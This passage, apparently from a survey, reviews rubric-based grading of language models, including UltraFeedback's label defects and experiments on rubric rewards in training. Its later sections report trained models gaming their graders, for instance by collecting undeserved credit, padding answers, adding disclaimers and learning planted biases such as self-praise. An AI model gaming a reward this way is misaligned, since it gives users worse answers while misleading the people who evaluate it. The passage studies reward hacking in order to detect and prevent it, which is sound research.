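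Giving the model a rubric also improved its agreement with human grades on law exams. Nagl reports that Cope and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 scripts from four US law finals. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Asking for a separate score on each element of the rubric brought no further gain.

Having a model elaborate a rubric can reduce agreement with human graders more than splitting it does. In *ResearchRubrics*, a model rewrote the experts' criteria with added qualifiers and examples, and macro F1 on yes-or-no verdicts fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to chance. Removing the experts' short examples lowered macro F1 by only 1 to 3 points. The human verdicts presumably still referred to the original criteria. If so, a rewrite that changed a requirement would lower agreement even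 if the grader followed the new text perfectly.

### Rubrics that models write for themselves

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write rubrics for four kinds of text and then grade with them. They checked a model's consistency by comparing its scores with and without sample gradings in the prompt. GPT-4o's two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 or more on three of the datasets and at 0.53 on summaries of biomedical articles.

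They then gave one model's rubric to other models. For dialogue, the intraclass correlation across models was 0.73 to 0.81 on Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 on GPT-4o's, with creativity and humor among the lowest. For the biomedical summaries, it was below 0.20 on every criterion from either model.

Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". For the biomedical summaries, task difficulty is at least as plausible an explanation. Even when the models used human-written rubrics, their scores correlated with the human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue. An intraclass correlation is also low when the texts are of similar quality, because there is little real variation for the graders to agree about. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the same models' scores on the same summaries under a human-written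 rubric and a model-written one.

### When experts can reasonably differ

Agreement with human graders is a weaker standard if an answer has no single correct grade. German exam law provides for such cases by barring examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if the sample solution takes a different approach.

A study of Thai bar exams by Akarajaradwong and colleagues (2026), which Nagl describes, shows how this can follow from gaps in the instructions. Three examiners graded 15 essays. Their agreement, measured with a chance-corrected coefficient similar to kappa, was 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit but only 0.36 overall. Where the regulation gave no rule, 22 of 26 language-model graders gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. A standard validation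 would count this as a success for the graders, although it is an example of the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe.

A rubric can allow several defensible ratings of the same answer, but human raters usually have to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this problem rating indeterminacy. According to Nagl, they found that language-model graders selected for agreement with these forced choices performed up to 31% worse than graders selected with a method that accepts several ratings.

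A comparison with human verdicts can favor the wrong grader. Suppose people give 100 verdicts, of which 70 are clear and 30 could reasonably go either way.

| | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 70 clear verdicts | 10 | 0 |
| Minority readings on the other 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Agreement with the majority | 90% | 85% |
| Agreement if either reading counts | 90% | 100% |

The usual comparison selects grader P, although grader Q made no mistakes. However, accepting several verdicts makes every grader look better as the rubric gets vaguer, because more verdicts become defensible. Researchers therefore have to report the number of cases with more than one defensible verdict along with the agreement.

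### When criteria change during grading

People also revise their standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people develop grading criteria with a language model. According to Siro and colleagues, criteria often emerged only once people saw the outputs, a pattern Shankar and colleagues named "criteria drift".

Drift in a human grader's standard can make a sound language-model grader look inaccurate. A doctor using the example rubric might accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as a warning in the first 50 answers, then read a few alarming ones and insist on a mention of breathing in the next 50. A model that applied the written criterion throughout would disagree with many of the doctor's early verdicts and few of the later ones. The overall agreement rate would not show that the doctor's standard had changed.

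Later work handles rubric changes during grading in different ways. Abdoli and colleagues deliberately left part of the rubric open. Experts fixed the positive criteria before any model was tested and added penalties after reading each answer. This catches unexpected errors, but two answers to the same question then face different penalties, which makes their scores harder to compare. Nagl would allow a correction during grading only as a new version of the rubric, with every script regraded on the changed criteria, because the law requires examiners to apply their standards equally to all candidates. A validation set needs the same treatment if all its labels are to reflect the same criteria.

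### Closer agreement without better grading

Agreement with human scores can also rise without any improvement in the grader. Suppose a scoring program records a 3 whenever it can't extract a score from the grader's reply, and someone replaces the rubric with a placeholder. If the change leaves more replies without an extractable score and most human scores are close to 3, the mean error may fall.

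A grader that gives every answer the same score can have a low mean absolute error. Suppose people give five answers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Recording a 3 every time produces a mean absolute error of 0.6, while a grader that reads every answer and is always one point off has an error of 1.0. The constant score contains no information about which answer is better. This would be obvious to anyone who tried to calculate a correlation, which is undefined when one set of scores never varies.

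Some of the results from Dev and colleagues may have a similar cause. With the prompts that DSPy produced for the DNA task, four models had the same mean error, 0.188, and the same standard error when compared with the baseline. On harmful requests, four models using the rewritten rubric had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Such close matches suggest that the graders returned nearly identical scores, perhaps a single value for every answer, although the report attributes DSPy's failure to overfitting on synthetic data. If so, these figures reflect a fault in the prompt or the software and are weak evidence about the two methods. Publishing the distribution of scores and the number of unreadable replies would show whether this happened.

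### What agreement can show about a rubric

If human graders and a language-model grader use the same rubric, high agreement between them shows only that the model can apply the rubric, including its defects, much as people do. Testing the rubric itself requires some of the human graders to judge the answers without it.

In JudgmentBench (Yang and colleagues, 2026), as Nagl describes it, practising attorneys judged model-written answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers written at three intended levels of quality. When the attorneys chose the better of two answers, their choices correlated with the intended order at 0.91. When they scored the answers with a rubric, the correlation was 0.15. A grader that matched the attorneys' rubric scores perfectly would have had the same low correlation. The gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary answers, because the prompts made all qualities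 of an answer rise and fall together, which favours overall impressions.

Human graders may also reveal a rubric's defect by overriding its points. Karp and colleagues (2025) gave a model grader the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish qualifying exam. The grader awarded three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examination committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rule that such errors override the other points might have closed the gap, but nobody has tested this.

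The rubric, the model grader, the software or the human graders may cause low agreement. The agreement figure does not distinguish between these causes, so low agreement is a reason to read the disputed answers.

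## Defects traced in preference data

Some developers of preference datasets publish the grader's scores and written explanations with the final labels, so others can trace a bad label to its cause. The best-studied case is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Zephyr, Tülu and other open chat models were trained on it, so a defect in its grading could affect models whose developers had never looked at the rubric.

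### From four ratings to one label

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt, producing about 256,000 answers. GPT-4 then rated every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate prompt, it wrote a critique of each answer that ended with an overall score.

| | Aspect ratings | Overall score |
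|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 5 on each of four aspects | 1 to 10 |
| Answers in one prompt | Four | One |
| Levels with a description | All five | Only the two ends |
| Text that goes with the score | A reason for the rating | A critique with advice |

A developer needs one number per answer to make preference pairs, which can be the overall score or the mean of the four aspect ratings. The answer with the highest number becomes "chosen" and one of the others becomes "rejected". The critique prompt lists the same four aspects, so the two numbers should measure roughly the same thing. But the mean weights the aspects equally, while GPT-4 decides how to weight them in the overall score.

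### Where the four aspects overlap

Cui and colleagues split quality into four aspects partly to reduce ambiguity. The wording of all four prompts appears in Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, a documentation page for a program that reproduces the grading (Argilla makes software for labelling data). The prompts share a good deal:

| Aspect | Main subject | Wording that overlaps with another aspect |
|---|---|---|
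| Instruction-following | The task's goal and restrictions | "alignment between output and intent" |
| Truthfulness | Invented or false content | "misleading or fabricated details"; new facts "not aligned with instructions or inputs" |
| Honesty | Whether confidence matches correctness | "accurate content without fabrication" |
| Helpfulness | Useful and correct information | "without misunderstandings or fabrication" |

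An invented fact can therefore lower three of the four ratings. If it lowers each by two points, the mean falls by 1.5, compared with 0.5 if only the truthfulness rating covered invented facts.

GPT-4's grades show the same repetition. The dataset's card on Hugging Face gives the example of a family planning a trip to Cairo. The grandparents can't walk far, and the others like adventure sports. One answer suggested rafting on the Nile and diving in the Red Sea, neither of which is practical on a short stay in Cairo. GPT-4 gave the answer 3 for honesty and 3 for truthfulness, citing those two activities both times. It also gave 2 for instruction-following and 3 for helpfulness, both times because the answer ignored the family's needs. The mean is 2.75. If GPT-4 had not counted the same faults again under honesty and helpfulness, and had given both a 5, the mean would have been 3.75.

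Correctness can also override the other criteria in the helpfulness rating. GPT-4 described one answer to a word puzzle as clear, relevant and detailed, then gave it a helpfulness score of 1 because the final word wasn't a palindrome.

Accuracy affects three quarters of the UltraFeedback score, but anyone who reads that the score averages four aspects will assume that truthfulness controls only a quarter of it. The overlap can be defended, because a wrong answer usually isn't helpful and a developer may want accuracy to dominate.

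The honesty scale partly measures knowledge. A correct and confident answer gets 5, while "I don't know" gets 3, the same as a confident answer with minor errors, so a model that admits it doesn't know something can't earn full marks for honesty. The helpfulness scale has no level that fits "I don't know", because levels 1 and 2 describe incorrect answers and level 3 requires useful information. GPT-4 had to pick a description that didn't fit, and another grader could reasonably have picked a different one.

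Argilla's prompts may not exactly match the ones GPT-4 received. Its instruction-following prompt is almost word for word the same as the one Cui and colleagues print, but the helpfulness records in the dataset contain a numbered "type" field, and Argilla's helpfulness prompt has no instruction to produce one. The overlap in the Cairo grades appears in GPT-4's own explanations, so it doesn't depend on Argilla's version.

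### Bad answers with a score of 10

In November 2023, Argilla sorted UltraFeedback's chosen answers by overall score and read the highest-scoring ones. Many had a score of 10 despite harsh critiques. Its staff found hundreds of such cases by hand and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 suspect examples.

An Argilla developer described the cause in a GitHub bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023). Answers with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. Multiplying by ten would produce this pattern. The developer suggested dividing the affected scores by ten but didn't identify the faulty code.

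GPT-4 correctly described the answers as bad in its critiques. The error arose when software processed the score, so no change to the rubric's wording would have prevented it.

The count of suspect examples is approximate. Another contributor to the bug report ran a sentiment classifier on the critiques of the top-scoring answers and found about 1,800 answers with a score of 10 but a clearly negative critique. The real number could be higher, because the classifier mistakenly rated as 99% positive a critique with the complaint that the model had "provided no output". If there were 2,000 bad examples, they would affect about 3% of the roughly 64,000 prompts in the dataset.

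### Overall scores or averaged ratings

Argilla avoided the faulty scores by switching to the mean of the four ratings. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. Even if all 2,000 suspect examples led to a different choice, the fault would account for only about 3 of those 50 percentage points.

Two methods that each picked one of four answers at random would differ 75% of the time, so a difference of 50% is large for two measures of the same four aims. Some of it probably comes from ties and near-ties. The overall score has ten whole-number levels and the mean of four ratings has 17 possible values, so two good answers can easily tie. Strong models' ratings were also close. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*, a database entry on the dataset, GPT-4's answers averaged 4.50 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's averaged 4.48. When answers are this close, a slight change in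 the weighting can change which one is labelled "chosen".

The rest could come from the weighting, from grading one answer at a time instead of four, or from variation between runs. Argilla didn't measure these separately.

Argilla then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, following the recipe that a Hugging Face team had used for Zephyr. The two models differ only in their preference data:

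| Test | Zephyr (overall scores) | Notus (averaged ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversation, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 57.45 | 54.37 |

Argilla emphasizes the higher AlpacaEval score, but the difference is small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1 point. The TruthfulQA result is unreliable for both models because UltraFeedback includes prompts from that test. Changing half of the chosen answers made little difference on these benchmarks, perhaps because most of the changes were between answers of similar quality.

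The comparison also can't show which scoring method is better, because Notus differs from Zephyr both in avoiding the faulty scores and in using averaged ratings. Argilla acknowledged that the choice between averaged ratings and corrected overall scores was still open.

Cui and colleagues made a similar comparison with reward models, which learn from preference pairs to give any answer a single score. They trained one model on averaged ratings and another on overall scores, then tested on four datasets how often each gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. The model trained on averaged ratings did so 71.0% of the time, and the other 69.9%. About three quarters of that gap comes from one dataset, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. On the other three, the two models were within a point of each other.

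UltraFeedback supplied only 45% of the training pairs for these reward models, and the rest were the same in both versions, which could have diluted a larger effect. Cui and colleagues suggest that averaged ratings did better because they are more precise or because GPT-4 saw all four answers together. The processing fault is a third possible reason. Their paper appeared a month before Argilla reported the bug, so the overall scores they used may have contained the fault.

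Both comparisons slightly favor averaging, but neither isolates its effect. For a developer, the stronger argument for averaging is that the individual ratings remain visible, so the mean can be recomputed with different weights. Changing the weights behind an overall score requires grading every answer again.

### Helpful answers and safe answers

None of UltraFeedback's four aspects is safety, so averaging their scores can't balance safety against the other aims. Cui and colleagues say they didn't deliberately include safety conversations and warn that models trained on the data could still behave unethically if users provoke them.

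*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tests how the labels fare under different standards. It re-scored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback and counted how often each scorer preferred the chosen answer:

| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's safety score, learned from separate safety data | 45.2% |

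The paper interprets the difference as evidence that the labels reflect one trade-off between helpfulness and safety, rather than a universal idea of quality. A missing criterion explains the difference at least as well. The rubric didn't include safety, so GPT-4's labels didn't come from weighing safety against helpfulness.

The scales show how this could produce a bad label. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, one model complies in full and another refuses. A grader that followed the four scales literally could give these ratings:

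| | Harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 1 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 5 |
| Honesty | 5 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of four | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Safety, if added | 1 | 5 |
| Mean of five | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The refusal gets 3 for honesty because the scale assigns that score to refusals. Adding safety as a fifth aspect of equal weight narrows the gap, but the harmful answer still becomes "chosen". Safety would need more than 2.5 times the weight of each other aspect to reverse the label. When aims conflict, a developer has to decide which should take priority and check that the weights produce that result. A separate rule for dangerous requests might be simpler.

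The re-scoring doesn't show that GPT-4 graded real answers this way. The safety scorer agreed with the labels on 45.2% of the 500 pairs, which is only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would miss 50% by at least this much about one time in 30. The scorer would agree 45% of the time if it reversed the label on a tenth of the pairs and effectively guessed on the rest. A slight preference for shorter or more cautious answers on every pair could produce the same rate. The first explanation implies a serious problem on a few prompts, while the second might have little to do with safety.

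A better test would select prompts where safety matters and have people choose between the answers. Without human judgments, a disagreement between the label and the safety score doesn't show which is right. The scorers also don't use UltraFeedback's rubric, so their agreement with GPT-4's labels depends on how similar their standards are to that rubric as well as how accurately GPT-4 applied it.

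### Other open preference datasets

The disagreement with general reward models isn't unusual. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in five open datasets with a single reward model. In UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, ORPO and HelpSteer, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to recognize than a slightly worse explanation.

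Some of these supposed errors must be near ties. In HelpSteer, the two answers in a pair often had nearly the same reward, so a small error in the reward model's scores could reverse their order. The four similar rates also aren't fully independent, because TuluDPO shares many examples with UltraFeedback.

HelpSteer is the most useful comparison for testing whether rubric wording causes the disagreements, because its labels come from human raters who followed different instructions. Its disagreement rate is similar to UltraFeedback's, whereas one might expect a clearly different rate if UltraFeedback's wording were the main cause. This suggests that close answers and reward model errors account for much of the disagreement in both datasets. The evidence is indirect, since the prompts and answers differ too.

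Djuhera and colleagues used their scores to build a cleaner dataset, UltraMix. They first kept well-written prompts whose chosen answer had the higher reward, removed low-reward answers and duplicates, and combined what remained. Next they added more mathematics and code, then a small set of information-seeking and reasoning examples. The table shows the average over 14 benchmarks for two models trained on each version. TuluDPO was the best of the original datasets.

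| Preference data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| First filtered mixture | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first filtered mixture was only 0.20 points better than TuluDPO for Llama and 0.92 points better for Qwen, and both models became slightly worse at following instructions. Adding back 20,000 pairs raised the averages by another 1.88 and 1.57 points, respectively. Filtering allowed better results with 30% less data, but much of the gain came from choosing a better mix of tasks. Djuhera and colleagues tested their filters separately and found that none was sufficient alone.

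These results therefore don't show how much harm the wrongly ordered pairs did. To measure that, researchers would have to reverse or remove only those pairs while keeping the number of examples and the mix of tasks the same. A filter based on a reward model also replaces one set of preferences with another. If the reward model favors long answers, for instance, filtering will remove the pairs in which a short answer was rightly chosen.

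### How much of the label error comes from rubrics

No published study separates the rubric's share of UltraFeedback's label errors from the rest, and even the total is uncertain. Skywork disagreed with 27% of the labels in the re-scoring, but it is sometimes wrong too. If the labels and Skywork were wrong independently and equally often, with error rate e, they would disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs. Setting this equal to 0.27 gives an error rate of about 16%. The labels' error rate would be 27% if Skywork were perfect, and below 16% if Skywork were wrong more often than the labels.

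Many pairs may have no correct label. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, with ties allowed. On average, two students gave the same verdict 56% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. GPT-4 agreed with individual students slightly more often, at 59.7%. When people disagree this much, a different rubric can change a label without making it more or less accurate.

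The processing fault is the only confirmed cause of wrong labels in UltraFeedback, and it affects about 3% of prompts. Overlap between the rubric's criteria clearly changes the ratings but probably reverses fewer labels than expected, because an answer with an invented fact would often lose even if the rubric penalized it only once. The missing safety criterion is more likely to produce plainly wrong labels, but only on prompts where safety matters, which are probably a small minority. Rubric design may therefore decide many close calls but cause a much smaller share of the clear errors.

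Regrading a few thousand of the prompts could replace this estimate with a measurement. The grader would score the same answers under the original instructions and under instructions to count each fault under only one aspect, with a rerun as the baseline. People could then judge which of the changed labels had improved. The sample would need to cover many kinds of prompts, because rubric edits that pass a validation benchmark can still shift preferences elsewhere, and those shifts can carry over into a trained model.

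## What trained models learn from flawed grading

When a grader's score is the reward, a grading error that affects few answers at the start of training can affect most of them by the end, whereas a wrong label in a preference dataset stays the same throughout. Measuring this requires training models. Aich and colleagues planted defects in rubrics but left that step for later work.

### Separating wrong credit from real improvement

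The most detailed study, from May 2026, is by Scale AI, another supplier of training and evaluation data. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four separate runs, one for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B). All other settings were the same. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the trained models' answers using the same rubrics.

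The researchers defined an exploitation rate to measure how much of the model's latest progress was undeserved. The model answered the same 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion counted as newly credited if the training grader marked it met now but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate was the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

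Suppose the training grader newly credits the warning (weight 3) and the pain relief (weight 1) in the example rubric, and the panel rejects only the warning. The rate is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

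The rate can rise even when exploitation isn't growing. The model writes a new answer each time, so some criteria switch between met and unmet by chance. Once real progress slows, these switches make up more of the new credit, which can raise the rate even after the model has stopped changing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this by measuring the share of all criteria, not just newly credited ones, that the training grader credits and a stronger grader rejects.

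The reward curves are better evidence, because chance switches can't make one grader's average rise while another's falls. In the medical run, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak grader still improved the model by this measure, but more than half of that training came after step 200 and brought no further gain.

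### What the grader wrongly credited

Partly met compound criteria, described earlier, accounted for 36.0% of the wrong credits across the four runs. In 34.6% of cases, the grader credited something the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the required one. These shares hardly changed during training or between the two graders, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the other grader. Training therefore doesn't seem to have made the model specialize in exploiting one weakness.

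Under the grading prompt, graders were to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part, so most of the compound errors presumably broke an explicit instruction. The prompt made an exception for lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where mentioning some of the items was enough. But rubric writers often use "including" to introduce things an answer must contain, and some of the disputed verdicts may come from that ambiguity.

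The panel can also be wrong. On about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, its three members had a macro F1 of 79.7 to 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini had 76.3. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so the 15–28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may not all be errors. The contrast between the two training graders is more certain, because GPT-4o-mini agreed less with both the panel and the experts than GPT-OSS-120B did. The researchers did only one training run per setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary from run to run.

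Marking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had the model write answers, and compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end.

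In the same check, the untrained model's answers scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the medical rubrics and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score above 0.38. The model could already do most of what the rubrics required, and its main difficulty was guessing which points a particular rubric contained. Covering everything the rubric might contain is a good strategy in that situation.

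### Higher rubric scores and lower ratings

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for faults in the rubrics themselves. They compared the untrained model with the medical model trained by GPT-OSS-120B on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three graders preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

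| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics suggests an explanation. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the score for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the score for avoiding them slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The score for safety disclaimers, which are probably among the easiest things to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

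Longer answers contained more false statements, but the proportion of claims that were false may not have risen. When individual prompts were tracked through training, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria made more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims was uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01), although a patient reading a longer answer would still encounter more errors.

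The graders without the rubrics also had instructions, so the comparison is less neutral than it sounds. They were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which closely matches the trained model's faults. The study therefore compares two rubrics, and someone who values thorough answers might prefer the original one. The drop in factual correctness is more worrying than the drop in the overall rating because it doesn't depend on how much a reader values brevity.

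A stronger training grader cut the fall in the overall rating by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. The evidence that the rubrics caused the remaining fall is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues never changed the rubrics and retrained the model. They suggest reweighting the criteria and adding negative ones as next steps.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

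*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) made changes of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric, and appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

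Training with the usual weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model's answer was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers blame compensation, where a weighted sum lets an answer make up for a missing decision with easy points elsewhere. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

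Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion. In the example rubric, the groups might be antibiotics and warning (7 points), cause and pain relief (2 points), and length (1 point). Answer A, which lacks the warning, would fall from 0.70 to 0.30, while answer B would stay at 0.90. ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends in a failure clause. Under such a clause, for example, an answer that delays urgent care could lose all the group's points.

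The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward. Each result for a trained model is the average of three training runs:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
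| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the way a rubric combines its verdicts can do harm even when the criteria stay the same. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, since a single overall score from 1 to 10 and a version that gave partial credit for each group (36.3) both did about as well as ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best overall results from a single rating. None of these methods awards points for each criterion separately.

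Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers by 42% helped, so verbosity was more a symptom than a cause, at least in this experiment.

Adding a missing criterion also helped. The criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It raised appropriateness under the weighted sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to the single overall score gave 44.1, close to the 44.9 expected if the two gains added up. This suggests that the missing criterion and the weighted sum are largely separate problems, which together explain roughly two thirds of the loss. That estimate is probably too high, because the added criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria used in the test.

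ProRubric's groups are compound criteria with "all of" wording, the kind that Dixit and Hosseini treated as a defect and split. In training, such criteria stop a model from earning points for meeting only part of a criterion, but they also make the first steps harder to learn. If a model gives a warning in only 10% of its answers, advising against the antibiotics earns it 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 on average, instead of 0.40 under the weighted sum. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

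Every version trained with a rubric reward remained below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness. The measured loss also depends on the grader. The scores in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agreement with physicians (0.62) was close to that of an average physician (0.65). Scores from a grader in the same family as the one used in training showed a loss of 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

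The effect varied by subject too. On a smaller test with the same four criteria for every subject, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while neither the single overall score nor grouping with the original wording recovered more than 3.2, so rewriting the criteria seems to have mattered more there.

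The model with the best appropriateness score in medicine, 66.3, was trained without any reward, by imitating published answers that were each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric. A rubric may do less damage when used to select among finished answers, as in building preference pairs, than when a model can adapt to it over hundreds of training steps. But the imitated answers may simply have been better than anything Qwen3-4B could write, which could also explain the result. The same training lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

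Other researchers change the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out criteria at random, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights them in response to the model's errors.

### Training with a known bias

When a model exploits an ordinary grader, several biases may be at work at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave the grader one bias of their choosing and watched what happened. In their test environment, CHERRL, one grader applies the rubric and gives a clean score from 0 to 1. Another checks only whether the answer has a certain feature. The model's reward is:

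reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

This is equivalent to adding a criterion for the feature with a third of the total weight. CHERRL can therefore be seen as a test of a hackable criterion throughout training.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four features on two kinds of task. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The table shows the training step at which the reward had pulled away from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers:

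| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| Fixed three-part format | 301 | Not exploited |

In the runs that rewarded particular words, the model filled its answers to instructions with "empower" and ended its health answers with phrases such as "feel free". It tended to learn a feature sooner if the feature was common in good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, which may be why the model took longest to learn it. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, and a feature's rarity may also affect how soon the model learns it.

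A smaller bonus only delayed the exploitation. For the word bias on HealthBench, it began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. Giving a doubtful criterion a low weight may therefore be poor protection in a long training run, although the smallest bonus tested was still 23% of the total weight.

The damage depended on which feature the model learned. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a bias scored 47.4. The model that learned the favored words scored 44.4 and the one that learned the favored closings scored 43.2, so both lost most of the benefit of training. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, well below the untrained model. Such harm may not show up on general benchmarks. The instruction-following model that praised itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, up from 10.3 before training, but its score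 on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

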